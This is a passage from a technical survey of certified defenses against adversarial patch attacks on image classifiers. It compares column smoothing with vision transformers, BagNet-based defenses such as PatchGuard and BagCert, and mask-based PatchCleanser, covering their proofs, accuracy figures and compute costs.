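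With 25-pixel columns, the smaller ECViT had a certified accuracy of 30.06%, compared with 31.9% for Salman and colleagues' ViT-S, which used a simpler recipe. ECViT's clean accuracy was about 2 points higher.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the convolutional ResNeXt-101, with 89 million parameters, also reached 36.69% certified accuracy with 37-pixel columns, almost 5 points more than their ordinary ViT-B of nearly the same size. A transformer is therefore not automatically the better base classifier, and the harm from a poorly chosen training recipe can outweigh the gain from the choice of architecture.

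### Starting from masked pretraining: ViP

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a transformer that learns by reconstructing images from which most of the tokens are missing. This pretraining needs no labels and exposes the network to many incomplete images before it learns to classify. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie (2022) used an MAE as the base classifier but kept the architecture and fine-tuning recipe of Salman and colleagues, so their results are good evidence about the effect of pretraining.

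With 19-pixel columns, the MAE version of ViT-B certified 40.3% of ImageNet images against 32 × 32 patches, 2 points more than Salman and colleagues' version, and its clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher. Fine-tuning for 60 epochs instead of 30 raised certified accuracy to 41.4%. The MAE networks did not have to go through ECViT's three stages, and they certified nearly as many images, although ECViT kept a clear lead in clean accuracy:

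| ViT-B, trained by | 19 pixels, clean | 19 pixels, certified | 37 pixels, clean | 37 pixels, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 69.3% | 38.3% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary training | 66.9% | 28.7% | 74.7% | 31.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, ECViT | 73.5% | 40.7% | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| Li and colleagues, MAE, 30 epochs | 70.4% | 40.3% | 75.8% | 40.4% |

A larger network helped more than longer training. With every fifth column evaluated, moving from the base MAE model to the large one raised the share of images certified from 39.6% to 45.4% and clean accuracy from 70.1% to 74.1%.

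Li and colleagues also used the MAE network for certified detection, which is a much easier task because most of the picture stays visible. The defense masks one small area at a time, choosing the positions so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and raises an alarm if the network's predictions differ. Against 2% patches, it certified 74.56% of ImageNet images with a clean accuracy of 83.66%, without fine-tuning on masked pictures. Zhou and colleagues got similar figures, 73.98% and 82.80%, when they reran the defense for *CrossCert*.

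The detection experiments provide more evidence that training matters apart from architecture. Li and colleagues compared three versions of ViT-B on patches of up to 33 × 33 pixels. The original version had a clean accuracy of 81.8% and certified 67.2% of images. DeiT, which Salman and colleagues had used, had almost the same clean accuracy (81.9%) but certified 71.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to data augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training. The MAE version certified 74.6%.

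They also extended detection to two patches at once. If each patch was at most 17 × 17 pixels, the MAE version certified 42.0% of images and the original ViT-B certified 22.2%.

### Newer networks

Certified accuracy with columns has hardly changed since 2022. ViP's 60-epoch model had already certified 41.4% before CostCert reported a top-1 figure of 41.0% in 2025. The most recent paper, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports 41.2% certified and 71.4% clean accuracy for a voting defense built on a vision transformer.

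Nobody appears to have published column-smoothing certificates for newer pretrained networks. Recent work on patches has mostly turned to masks, often with familiar networks. *CertMask* uses ResNetV2-50 and ViT-B/16. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* uses a ResNet, an ordinary ViT and an MAE model.

The best architecture for classifying masked images also depends on the defense. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, three earlier detection defenses certified 64.9% of ImageNet images with the ordinary ViT and 55.9% with the ResNet. The paper's own defense, HiCert, certified more with the ResNet (73.6%) than with the ViT (70.1%).

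For column smoothing, the large MAE model's certified accuracy of 45.4% is still well above the results from 2025 and 2026. It also outperforms the base model, which suggests that a larger or better pretrained transformer could raise certified accuracy further without changing the proof.

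## Making the votes affordable at ImageNet scale

A smoothed classifier runs the base classifier once for every ablation, so its running time depends mainly on the number of ablations. In Levine and Feizi's 2020 work, column smoothing took 2.49 GPU-seconds per ImageNet image, or about 35 GPU-hours for the 50,000-image validation set. A year later, Salman and colleagues cut the running time to about five times that of an ordinary ResNet-50 by making the network skip the blank parts of each ablation and evaluating only every tenth column.

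### Counting forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. Random ablation normally needs 11,000 forward passes per image, counting both batches of samples. For derandomized smoothing, the number depends on the image size. The times in this table are estimates based on an ordinary ResNet-50, which took 0.67 seconds to classify 1,024 images on an A100 GPU.

| Ablations of a 224 × 224 image | Forward passes | Estimated time per image |
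|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 1 | 0.65 milliseconds |
| Random ablation | 11,000 | 7 seconds |
| Every block | 50,176 | 33 seconds |
| Every column | 224 | 0.15 seconds |
| Every tenth column | 23 | 0.015 seconds |

Jia and colleagues' 100,000 random ablations would take more than a minute per image. Evaluating every block takes longer than ordinary random ablation, even though the set of blocks is small and fixed. In derandomized smoothing, certifying a prediction takes almost no extra time, because the certificate uses the same votes as the prediction.

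Levine and Feizi's figure of 2.49 GPU-seconds per image comes from processing 1,000 images in 622 seconds on four 2080 Ti GPUs. It is about 17 times the table's estimate for columns. Their images were 299 pixels wide, which meant more columns per image and 1.8 times as many pixels per pass. Together, these account for a factor of about 2.4. Much of the rest probably comes from the older GPUs, and the timings by Salman and colleagues also leave out loading the images and moving them to the GPU.

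### Dropping the blank tokens

A convolutional network does as much work on a 19-pixel column as on a whole picture, but a vision transformer can skip the blank squares. Salman and colleagues process each ablation as follows:

1. Turn the whole ablated image into 196 tokens, including the blank squares.
2. Drop every token whose square contains no retained pixels.
3. Pass the remaining tokens through the self-attention layers and read off the label.

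Each token receives its position information before any are dropped, so the remaining tokens still indicate where the column was in the image. The certificate remains valid because the column's position alone determines which tokens to drop. If the patch does not touch a column, the network receives the same tokens with or without the attack.

For n tokens, each a list of d numbers, the cost of a forward pass grows roughly as

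n²d + nd².

The first term is for self-attention, which relates every token to every other token. The second is for the fully connected layers, which process each token separately. Reducing the tokens from 196 to 28 cuts the first term by a factor of 49 and the second by a factor of 7. The second term is larger when d exceeds n, as in ViT-B, where d is 768, so the overall speedup should be close to sevenfold. ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds to classify 1,024 whole images, so 224 full passes would take 213 seconds. With token dropping they took 31.5 seconds, a 6.8-fold speedup.

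Salman and colleagues estimate the number of remaining tokens as hb/p², where h is the image height, b the column width and p the side of the square each token covers. This gives 16.6 tokens for a 19-pixel column, which is too low because the network cannot keep part of a token. The column overlaps two of the 14 vertical strips of tokens, or 28 tokens, at 14 of every 16 starting positions, and three strips, or 42 tokens, at the other two.

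The table compares the formula with the actual average and with the measured times for 1,024 images at all 224 column positions.

| Column width | Tokens by the formula | Tokens kept on average | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 16.6 | 29.8 | 14.0 s | 31.5 s |
| 25 pixels | 21.9 | 35.0 | 20.6 s | 31.5 s |
| 37 pixels | 32.4 | 45.5 | 20.6 s | 58.7 s |

The times rise in steps, at different column widths for the two networks. This would make sense if each time came from a single column position, which might overlap two, three or four strips, rather than from an average over all positions. Based on the average token counts, a 25-pixel column should take about 18% longer than a 19-pixel one, and a 37-pixel column about 50% longer.

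Token dropping barely helps random ablation, because scattered pixels leave almost no square empty. With 1,000 retained pixels out of 50,176, a given 16 × 16 square has about a 0.6% chance of being empty, so on average only about one of the 196 tokens can be dropped. With 500 retained pixels, only about 15 can be dropped on average. A column of 19 × 224 pixels keeps more than four times as many pixels as the 1,000-pixel ablation, but needs about a seventh of the tokens.

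### Evaluating only some of the columns

Salman and colleagues also evaluated fewer columns, keeping only those that start at positions 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is the stride. A stride of 10 leaves 23 columns, starting at positions 0, 10, …, 220. The column width, which Levine and Feizi called s, is b in this notation.

A patch m pixels wide touches every column that starts within a certain run of m + b − 1 neighboring positions. A run of that length contains at most

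Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

multiples of s, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19-pixel columns, a 32 × 32 patch and a stride of 10, the run is 50 positions long, so Δ is 5.

The 2021 preprint gives the formula as ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, with the stride where the column width should be. This is probably a slip caused by the two meanings of s. The misprinted formula does not depend on the column width, so with wide columns it would lead a defender to issue false certificates. The version that Salman and colleagues published at the CVPR conference leaves the formula to an appendix.

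Only the version with b fits the preprint's results. For 19-pixel columns at a stride of 10, it gives 5 attackable votes for patches covering 1% or 2% of the image, and 6 for 3%. Certified accuracy should therefore be the same at 1% and 2%, and it is for all six networks, including ViT-B at 36.9%. The misprinted formula gives 4, 5 and 5, so accuracy should be the same at 2% and 3%, but ViT-B's falls to 31.4% at 3%.

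### Why the loss of accuracy depends on rounding

The next table shows the smallest vote margin that certifies a prediction for ViT-B with 19-pixel columns, calculated from the formula with b, and the resulting certified accuracy.

| Patch | Margin needed, all columns | Margin needed, stride 10 | Certified, all columns | Certified, stride 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 23 (1%) | 83 of 224 (37.1%) | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 43.8% | 36.9% |
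| 32 × 32 (2%) | 101 of 224 (45.1%) | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 38.3% | 36.9% |
| 39 × 39 (3%) | 115 of 224 (51.3%) | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 34.3% | 31.4% |

Striding loses only 1.4 points for 32 × 32 patches because 50 positions divide evenly by 10. It loses 6.9 points for 23 × 23 patches because 41 positions round up to 5 votes, the same number as 50 positions. A 33 × 33 patch would need the same margin as a 39 × 39 one.

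The best column width can change for the same reason. ViT-B certified the most images against 32 × 32 patches with 25-pixel columns when it evaluated every column. At a stride of 10, that width certified the fewest of the three tested, at 35.2%, compared with 36.9% for 19 pixels and 36.1% for 37. With 25-pixel columns, the patch touches columns starting at 56 positions, so at a stride of 10 it can affect up to 6 votes. Widening the columns to 29 pixels would not raise that limit. A defender should therefore choose the width and stride together for the largest patch they want to certify against.

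Rounding also explains how a larger stride can give higher certified accuracy, as Salman and colleagues observed. Changing the stride doesn't require retraining, so trying several takes little compute.

### Columns that wrap around the edge

The formula assumes evenly spaced columns. If the columns wrap around from the right edge to the left, a stride of 10 breaks this assumption, because 224 is not a multiple of 10. The last column starts at position 220, and the next one starts only 4 pixels later, at position 0.

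Suppose a 32-pixel patch covers pixel columns 0 to 31. It touches the ablations that start at 0, 10, 20 and 30. It also touches those that start at 210 and 220, because they wrap around the right edge. The 19 pixels of the ablation starting at 210, for example, continue through pixel columns 0 to 4. The patch therefore touches six ablations, one more than the formula allows.

That one vote can make a certificate false. If the vote is 17–6, the margin of 11 passes the test for Δ = 5. But an attacker who switches six of the winner's votes to the runner-up changes the result to 11–12. The same problem occurs at a stride of 5, where the maximum number of touched columns is 11 instead of 10.

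The defender can find the right number by counting the columns touched at each patch position and taking the largest count. Alternatively, a stride that divides 224, such as 7, 8, 14 or 16, keeps the spacing equal across the edge and makes the formula correct. With a stride of 14 and 25-pixel columns, a 32 × 32 patch touches exactly 4 of 16 columns. The required margin is then 9 votes, or 56% of the total, about the same share as the 13 of 23 required for 19-pixel columns at a stride of 10. This setting would need fewer passes and show the network wider strips, but its accuracy would have to be measured.

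The edge may affect the published results for strided columns, depending on how the released code places and counts the columns there. This is worth checking before reusing those results or the code.

### Time saved and accuracy lost

The times below are for 1,024 images on an A100, averaged over 50 trials. Columns are 19 pixels wide except in the last row, and certified accuracy is for 32 × 32 patches.

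| Classifier | Columns evaluated | Time | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | none | 0.67 s | 76.1% | none |
| Ordinary ViT-B | none | 0.95 s | 81.8% | none |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | all 224 | 149.5 s | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Smoothed ViT-S | all 224 | 14.0 s | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Smoothed ViT-B | all 224 | 31.5 s | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Smoothed ViT-B | every fifth | 6.30 s | 69.0% | 37.7% |
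| Smoothed ViT-B | every tenth | 3.15 s | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel columns | every tenth | 5.87 s | 72.6% | 36.1% |

With every tenth column, ViT-B is 47 times as fast as the smoothed ResNet-50 and certifies twice as many images. It is ten times as fast as with all 224 columns, but loses 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of certified accuracy. It still takes 4.7 times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50, but that is only about 3 milliseconds per image. Certifying the whole validation set would take under three minutes, compared with about two hours for the smoothed ResNet-50.

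The strided times are exactly the full times divided by the stride, so Salman and colleagues probably calculated rather than measured them. This introduces an error too small to matter here: using every tenth column takes 23 passes, not 22.4, which would make the time 3.24 seconds.

Convolutional networks can also use striding, but they cannot drop tokens. Evaluating only every tenth column cut Wide ResNet-101-2's time from 694.5 seconds to 69.5, which is still 22 times as long as ViT-B takes at the same stride, and lowered its certified accuracy from 28.1% to 25.8%. Even ResNet-18, with about a seventh of ViT-B's parameters, is slower than ViT-B when both evaluate every column (39.8 seconds against 31.5).

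Chen and colleagues' ECViT reduces the number of passes from the image width to the column width, but each pass handles more tokens.

Training compute does not grow with the number of columns, because the network trains on only one random column of each picture per epoch. Fine-tuning for 30 epochs uses about 38 million ablations, while certifying the validation set once with every column uses 11 million. Transformers also train faster when they drop the blank tokens.

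### Blocks on ImageNet

Evaluating every block of every validation image would take 2.5 billion forward passes. Salman and colleagues made experiments with blocks feasible by dropping tokens and using a stride in both directions. The number of blocks a patch can affect is then the square of the column formula, ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉², where b is the side of the block. The preprint has the same misprint in this formula.

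For ViT-S with 75-pixel blocks, token dropping made each pass 4.85 times as fast. The preprint states that a stride of 10 then makes the smoothed classifier only 2.8 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50, but its other timings imply a factor of about 65. A stride of 10 leaves 23 × 23 = 529 blocks. ViT-S takes 0.4 seconds for 1,024 whole pictures, so it needs about 0.08 seconds for one block from each and about 44 seconds for all 529. The factor of 2.8 matches 22.4 passes, which suggests that the calculation applied the stride in only one direction.

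Blocks also certified fewer images than columns. Salman and colleagues tried block sizes from 55 to 115 pixels with strides of 7, 10 and 14, and the best setting for ViT-B was up to 5 points below column smoothing. Evaluating all 50,176 of the 75-pixel blocks did not beat columns either, so striding was not the cause.

A 32 × 32 patch can touch almost the same share of 75-pixel blocks (22.4%) as of 19-pixel columns (22.3%), so the share of attackable votes does not explain the gap. The number of pixels kept does not explain it either, since a block keeps more than a column (5,625 against 4,256). The base classifier must therefore be producing less decisive votes from blocks, perhaps because many of them miss the object, as may also happen on CIFAR-10.

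Wrapping may also contribute. There is one block for each pixel, so blocks that cross an edge have to continue on the opposite side. About 55% of 75-pixel blocks wrap, which splits them into two or four pieces, compared with 8% of 19-pixel columns. The network then has to recognize an object from fragments at opposite edges or corners of the picture. Salman and colleagues did not test either explanation or settle on a cause.

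They did find that a stride of 18 certified about as many images as using every 75-pixel block. That stride leaves 13 × 13 = 169 blocks, about 1/300 as many. But the edge problem is worse for blocks because the count along each axis is squared. The formula gives 36 attackable blocks at this stride, while a 32 × 32 patch near the top left corner can touch 49 if the blocks wrap around. That would raise the attacker's share of the votes from 21% to 29%, so a defender using this stride needs to count the touched blocks at each patch position.

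## The alternative of limiting how far each feature sees

Column smoothing limits a patch's influence by running the network on many narrow pieces of the picture. A convolutional network can limit it similarly in a single forward pass if each feature depends on only a small window of the picture.

### Counting the features a patch can reach

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a grid of features, each a list of numbers that describes the area around one position. A feature's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. A layer with 3 × 3 filters combines each position with its immediate neighbors, so two such layers give a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels and three give 7 × 7. The receptive field grows faster if some layers skip positions. In ResNet-50 it is 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so a patch anywhere in the image can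 influence most of the features.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, reduced ResNet-50's receptive field by replacing many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't combine neighboring positions. Their network, BagNet, comes in versions with windows 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. It turns each feature into a score for every class, called the feature's evidence, and averages the evidence over the grid. Brendel and Bethge wanted a network whose decisions were easy to explain, but the small windows also suit patch defenses.

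The counting works as it does for strided columns, with the window size in place of the column width. If the windows are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, an m × m patch overlaps at most ⌈(m + r − 1)/s⌉ of them in each direction, so it can reach at most

Δ = ⌈(m + r − 1)/s⌉²

features. These windows don't wrap around the edge of the image, so the formula needs no correction there.

BagNet-17 has a stride of 8 and produces 26 × 26 = 676 features from a 224-pixel image. A 32 × 32 patch can affect 36 of them, or 5.3%, whereas smoothing with 19-pixel columns lets the same patch affect 22.3% of the votes. The network computes all the features in one pass because it processes the shared parts of overlapping windows only once.

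Choosing the window size is similar to choosing the column width. *PatchGuard* compares the three BagNets on ImageNette, a 10-class subset of ImageNet, using the masking defense described below. The patches are 32 × 32, and the table's middle column follows from the formula.

| Window | Features a patch can reach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 25 of 729 (3.4%) | 91.8% | 82.8% |
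| 17 × 17 | 36 of 676 (5.3%) | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 33 × 33 | 64 of 576 (11.1%) | 96.3% | 86.0% |

### Clipping the evidence

A patch that affects only a few features can still change BagNet's prediction, because BagNet averages the evidence from all features without limiting how much each can contribute. For example, if a patch makes each of its 36 features give an evidence of 40 for a wrong class, their total is 1,440. This exceeds the 1,280 that the other 640 features would contribute to the correct class at 2 each. In an ablation vote, by contrast, each ablation can add at most one vote to a label's total.

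*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits each feature's contribution by replacing its evidence u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. The classifier predicts the label with the largest sum of these values. To certify a prediction, the defender adds up each label's clipped evidence from the features outside the patch's reach. The top label's sum must exceed the runner-up's by more than 2Δ, where Δ is the number of features within the patch's reach, because each of those features can at worst give −1 to the top label and 1 to the runner-up.

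This requires strong evidence from ordinary features. Against a 32 × 32 patch, the lead has to exceed 72 over the remaining 640 features, or about 0.11 per feature. The function maps zero evidence to −0.76, and raising that output by 0.11 takes evidence of about 4.5. Even against a rival class with no evidence, the correct class would need to average this much across the whole picture, including the background.

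The certified accuracy is correspondingly low. On ImageNet, against patches covering 2% of the image, the PatchGuard team measured a certified accuracy of 7.1% and a clean accuracy of 49.5%. For the same defense, Han, Xu and colleagues measured 13.7% certified and 53.5% clean accuracy in *ScaleCert* (2021). On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, the two teams measured certified accuracies of 9.3% and 16.2%, respectively.

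### Masking the strongest region

With BagNet, PatchGuard sets all negative evidence to zero but puts no upper limit on positive evidence. It then masks each label's strongest region, as it does with column votes. The region is a square of features as large as the part of the grid that a patch can affect, which is 6 × 6 features for a 32 × 32 patch. PatchGuard then predicts the label with the largest remaining total.

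The mask removes at least as much evidence as the patch adds, so a wrong label can never end with more than its evidence outside the patch's reach. The correct label can lose its evidence within that reach and also its strongest remaining group. The defender can certify the prediction if, for every patch position, the correct label's remaining evidence still exceeds the most that any rival can end with. Suppose the correct label has a total of 100, with 20 within the patch's reach, and a rival has a total of 40, with 5 within reach. The rival can end with at most 40 − 5 = 35. If the correct label's strongest remaining group holds 25, the label ends with at least 100 − 20 − 25 = 55, so this patch position is safe.

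The mask barely lowers accuracy on clean images because a BagNet rarely depends on one small area. On ImageNette, BagNet-17 was 95.9% accurate without a mask and 95.8% accurate on average when the team removed every possible 6 × 6 group in turn. The defense can therefore mask every image, attacked or not. The team also tried masking only when the strongest group held more than a set share of a label's evidence. With a threshold of 0.6, clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but certified accuracy fell from 86.7% to 38.7%.

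On ImageNet, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 certified 26.0% of images against patches covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. The team fine-tuned the network while masking the region with the most evidence for the correct class, which trained it to use evidence from more of the image. Without this step, the same defense certified only 13.3%.

The method does worse on CIFAR-10, where BagNet-17 certified 47.3% of images against 5 × 5 patches, compared with 57.7% when PatchGuard used column votes. The team suggests that most small pieces of such tiny images contain too little information to be recognizable.

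### Training for the certified margin

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* introduces BagCert, which returns to plain voting. Each feature scores every label 1 or 0, so it can support several labels or none, and the label with the most support wins. BagCert certifies a prediction if, for every possible patch position, the winning label's lead among the features the patch doesn't touch exceeds the number of features it does touch.

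BagCert trains the network directly for a large vote margin. A margin of 300 certifies a prediction against any patch that touches fewer than 150 features. If patches were equally likely to touch any number of features from 0 to 250, the prediction would be safe against 60% of them. The training loss is based on this share, and it falls as the margin between the correct label and the other label with the most votes grows, up to a cap M, expressed as a fraction of all the features.

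The 0-or-1 score comes from a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so BagCert can't train the network with that gradient. It computes the scores with the step function but updates the weights using the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve. For ImageNet, it also adds a term that rewards scoring one class clearly above the others, because without it the network tended to produce nearly constant scores.

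On CIFAR-10, the best model used 7 × 7 windows and M = 0.5, and reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches. Its cap corresponds to a margin of 512 out of 1,024 features, which is about what a 10 × 10 patch requires under the general margin condition. The same model certified a useful share of images up to that size, so the defender doesn't have to train a new one for each patch size. Slides from Bosch (2021), where BagCert was developed, report that certifying 10,000 images took 40.6 seconds with this window size, 788 seconds with block smoothing and 28 seconds with column smoothing.

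BagCert also handles wide, flat patches better than column smoothing does. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high touches 27 of the 32 columns when each is 4 pixels wide, so column smoothing cannot certify anything. Its results for square patches are therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a long strip of tape across a sign. BagCert certified at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images against 24-pixel patches of every shape tested. PatchGuard was similarly stable on ImageNet, certifying 11.7% to 15.3% of images against patches of roughly 2,100 to 2,300 pixels, from 16 × 144 to 144 × 16, but it needs a mask of the right shape.

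On ImageNet, BagCert certified 22.9% of images against 2% patches, or 18.9% with the general margin condition. The paper says this beats every earlier defense, but PatchGuard certified 26.0%. The comparison probably used an earlier version of PatchGuard, since the paper cites the first preprint, from May 2020.

### Keeping only the strongest early activations

ScaleCert restricts an early layer rather than the receptive field. Han and colleagues observed that patches tend to produce unusually strong, localized activations in a network's first layers. In 75% of attacked images, the 200 strongest positions in the first layer formed a single cluster, while more than 75% of clean images had over three clusters.

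ScaleCert keeps only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions in the chosen early layer and sets the rest to zero. It then finds which parts of the picture feed the surviving positions, covers those parts with one mask at a time, and runs the whole network on each masked picture. If the masked predictions disagree with the original one in a consistent area, it raises an alarm.

An image is certified if the network labels every masked version of the clean image correctly. If an attacker then adds a patch that changes the answer, some of the masks cover the patch completely. With such a mask, the image is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the network returns the correct label, and the disagreement with the changed answer triggers the alarm.

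The proof therefore depends on the masks, and the observation about clusters only motivates the design. Restricting the early layer reduces the number of masks and, according to Han and colleagues, removes some of the noise that causes false disagreements. With 25 to 64 masks, a prediction took 219 to 508 milliseconds on a V100 GPU. An earlier detection defense that tries every mask position would need 36,481 network runs per image.

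ScaleCert certified detection of 2% patches on 55.4% of ImageNet images, with a clean accuracy of 58.5%. Its pruned network labels about 74% of clean images correctly before masking, which suggests that false alarms account for much of the low clean accuracy. The detection version of PatchGuard certified 33.9%, and Li and colleagues later certified 74.56% with a masked autoencoder. These detection figures cannot be compared directly with the recovery results above.

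### Whether PatchGuard is brittle

Salman and colleagues object that PatchGuard gives no protection against patches even slightly larger than the size the defender prepared for. They report these certified accuracies on ImageNet:

| Defense | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard set for 1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard set for 2% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard set for 3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
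| Column smoothing, ResNet-50 (Levine and Feizi) | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, 19-pixel columns | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

The drop to zero follows from the masking rule. A 33 × 33 patch can reach 7 × 7 features, but a mask sized for 32 × 32 patches removes only 6 × 6. At least 13 corrupted features then remain in the total, and the rule doesn't limit their evidence. A ceiling on each feature's evidence would bound the damage. On ImageNette, a ceiling of 50 lowered BagNet-17's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, but PatchGuard's published certificates don't use a ceiling.

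The PatchGuard paper had already argued that a defender can choose a mask larger than necessary. On ImageNette, using a mask large enough for 4.5% patches lowered the share of images certified against 1% patches only from 89.0% to 86.0%, and clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.6%. These figures rely on a tighter proof for small patches. A mask larger than the patch also removes some of the rival class's genuine evidence, which lowers the total that class can reach. The second row of the table omits this gain, so PatchGuard set for 2% patches could probably certify somewhat more than 26.0% of images against 1% patches.

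The argument is weaker on CIFAR-10, where a mask sized for 8 × 8 patches reduced certified accuracy against 2 × 2 patches from 63.8% to 52.8%. It also doesn't help a defender who has underestimated the patch size. In column smoothing, an image with a large vote margin is safe against larger patches with the same settings. BagCert has the same advantage, so the brittleness comes from how PatchGuard combines evidence, not from its small windows.

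### What the small windows miss

A network whose features each depend on a small window can't detect how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Their networks recognized the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the anglers holding it, and mistook lettering on clothes for a book jacket.

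BagNet-17 labels 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly without any defense, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Changing how the features are combined is unlikely to recover much of that loss. Column smoothing gives the network more pixels for each vote, since a full-height column 19 pixels wide contains 4,256 pixels, while a 17 × 17 window contains 289.

The advantage of this approach was speed. In the PatchGuard team's tests, PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image with BagNet-17, while column smoothing took 387.9 with a ResNet-50. Vision transformers have since removed most of this advantage. In Salman and colleagues' timings, PatchGuard took 3.05 seconds for 1,024 images, and column smoothing with ViT-B took 3.15 seconds when it used only every tenth column. ViT-B also certified 36.9% of images against 2% patches, compared with 26.0% for PatchGuard, and its clean accuracy was almost 14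 points higher. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restricts the window only in the network's earlier layers, so the later layers can still relate distant parts of the image.

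## The alternative of covering the patch with masks

Column smoothing and BagNets protect a prediction by basing it on many small pieces of the picture. Masking defenses instead keep almost the whole picture and hide one small area at a time, choosing the areas so that at least one contains the entire patch. With that area hidden, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with the same area hidden, so the attacker cannot influence the network's answer. However, the defender does not know which of the network's answers is unaffected.

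### Building the set of masks

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, starts from an assumed patch size and a number of masks. Consider one axis of the image first. If masks are m pixels wide and start s pixels apart, every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide fits completely inside one of them. For a 32-pixel patch, a 224-pixel image and six masks per axis, the spacing and width are

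s = ⌈(224 − 32 + 1) / 6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64.

The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the image. Combining the six horizontal and six vertical positions gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels.

Using fewer masks saves computation, but each mask must be larger. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of masks. The last column gives the number of different pictures that one or two masks can produce, which matters for certification.

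| Masks per axis | Spacing | Mask size | Share of image hidden by one mask | Masks | Pictures with one or two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 × 128 | 32.7% | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 96 × 96 | 18.4% | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 49 | 80 × 80 | 12.8% | 16 | 136 |
| 6 | 33 | 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 36 | 666 |
| 193 | 1 | 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 37,249 | about 694 million |

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser classifies an image as follows:

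1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the 36 resulting pictures. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If all of these two-mask pictures get the same label as the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

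Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the network classify it as "cat". In the first round, 34 masks leave enough of the patch visible to produce "cat", one mask covers the patch and produces "dog", and one produces "fox" by chance. An ordinary majority vote would therefore give the wrong label, "cat".

In the second round, the mask that gave "dog" already covers the patch. Adding a second mask hides only a little more of a clean picture, so the answer stays "dog". The mask that gave "fox" leaves the patch at least partly visible, but one of the second masks covers it, and the answer changes to "dog". PatchCleanser therefore rejects "fox" and returns "dog".

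### Why correct answers under every pair of masks are enough

The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks from the set. A pair may consist of the same mask twice, so the network must also be correct under each mask alone. Xiang and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser then returns the correct label for every attacked version of the image, as long as the patch is no larger than assumed.

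Let y be the correct label, and let m* be a mask that covers the patch. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways:

- If all the first-round answers agree, they agree on y, because the picture masked by m* is clean and the network labels it y.
- If a mask passes the second round, all its two-mask pictures have the same label. One of those pictures has m* as the second mask, so it contains no trace of the patch and its label is y. The label returned is therefore y.
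- If no mask passes, the most common label must be y. Otherwise m* would have disagreed with the majority, gone through the second round, and passed it, because every picture masked by m* and another mask is clean and has the label y.

Like the vote-counting proofs, this one assumes the attacker can choose the network's answer to every picture where any of the patch remains visible. It works for any classifier, however much of the image each feature depends on.

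### Accuracy and computation

With a ViT-B/16 transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against 32 × 32 patches. The same network was 84.8% accurate without the defense. Clean accuracy drops only slightly because an image can fail certification and still get the right label. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser reached 81.6% clean accuracy and 53.0% certified accuracy. Column smoothing reached at most 45.4% certified accuracy, with the large MAE model.

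Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimized against the undefended transformer, which reduced its accuracy to zero. PatchCleanser classified 69.9% of the attacked images correctly and had certified 63.6% of the same set.

Most clean images need 36 forward passes, because all the first-round predictions agree. Each mask whose prediction disagrees with the majority adds another 35. An attack that causes many disagreements can therefore slow a prediction, which takes up to 666 passes if the defense reuses results for repeated pairs of masks. Certification needs all 666 masked images, unless the defender stops at the first wrong prediction. On a 2080 Ti GPU, a prediction took 672 milliseconds on average, compared with 17 for the undefended transformer. With four masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

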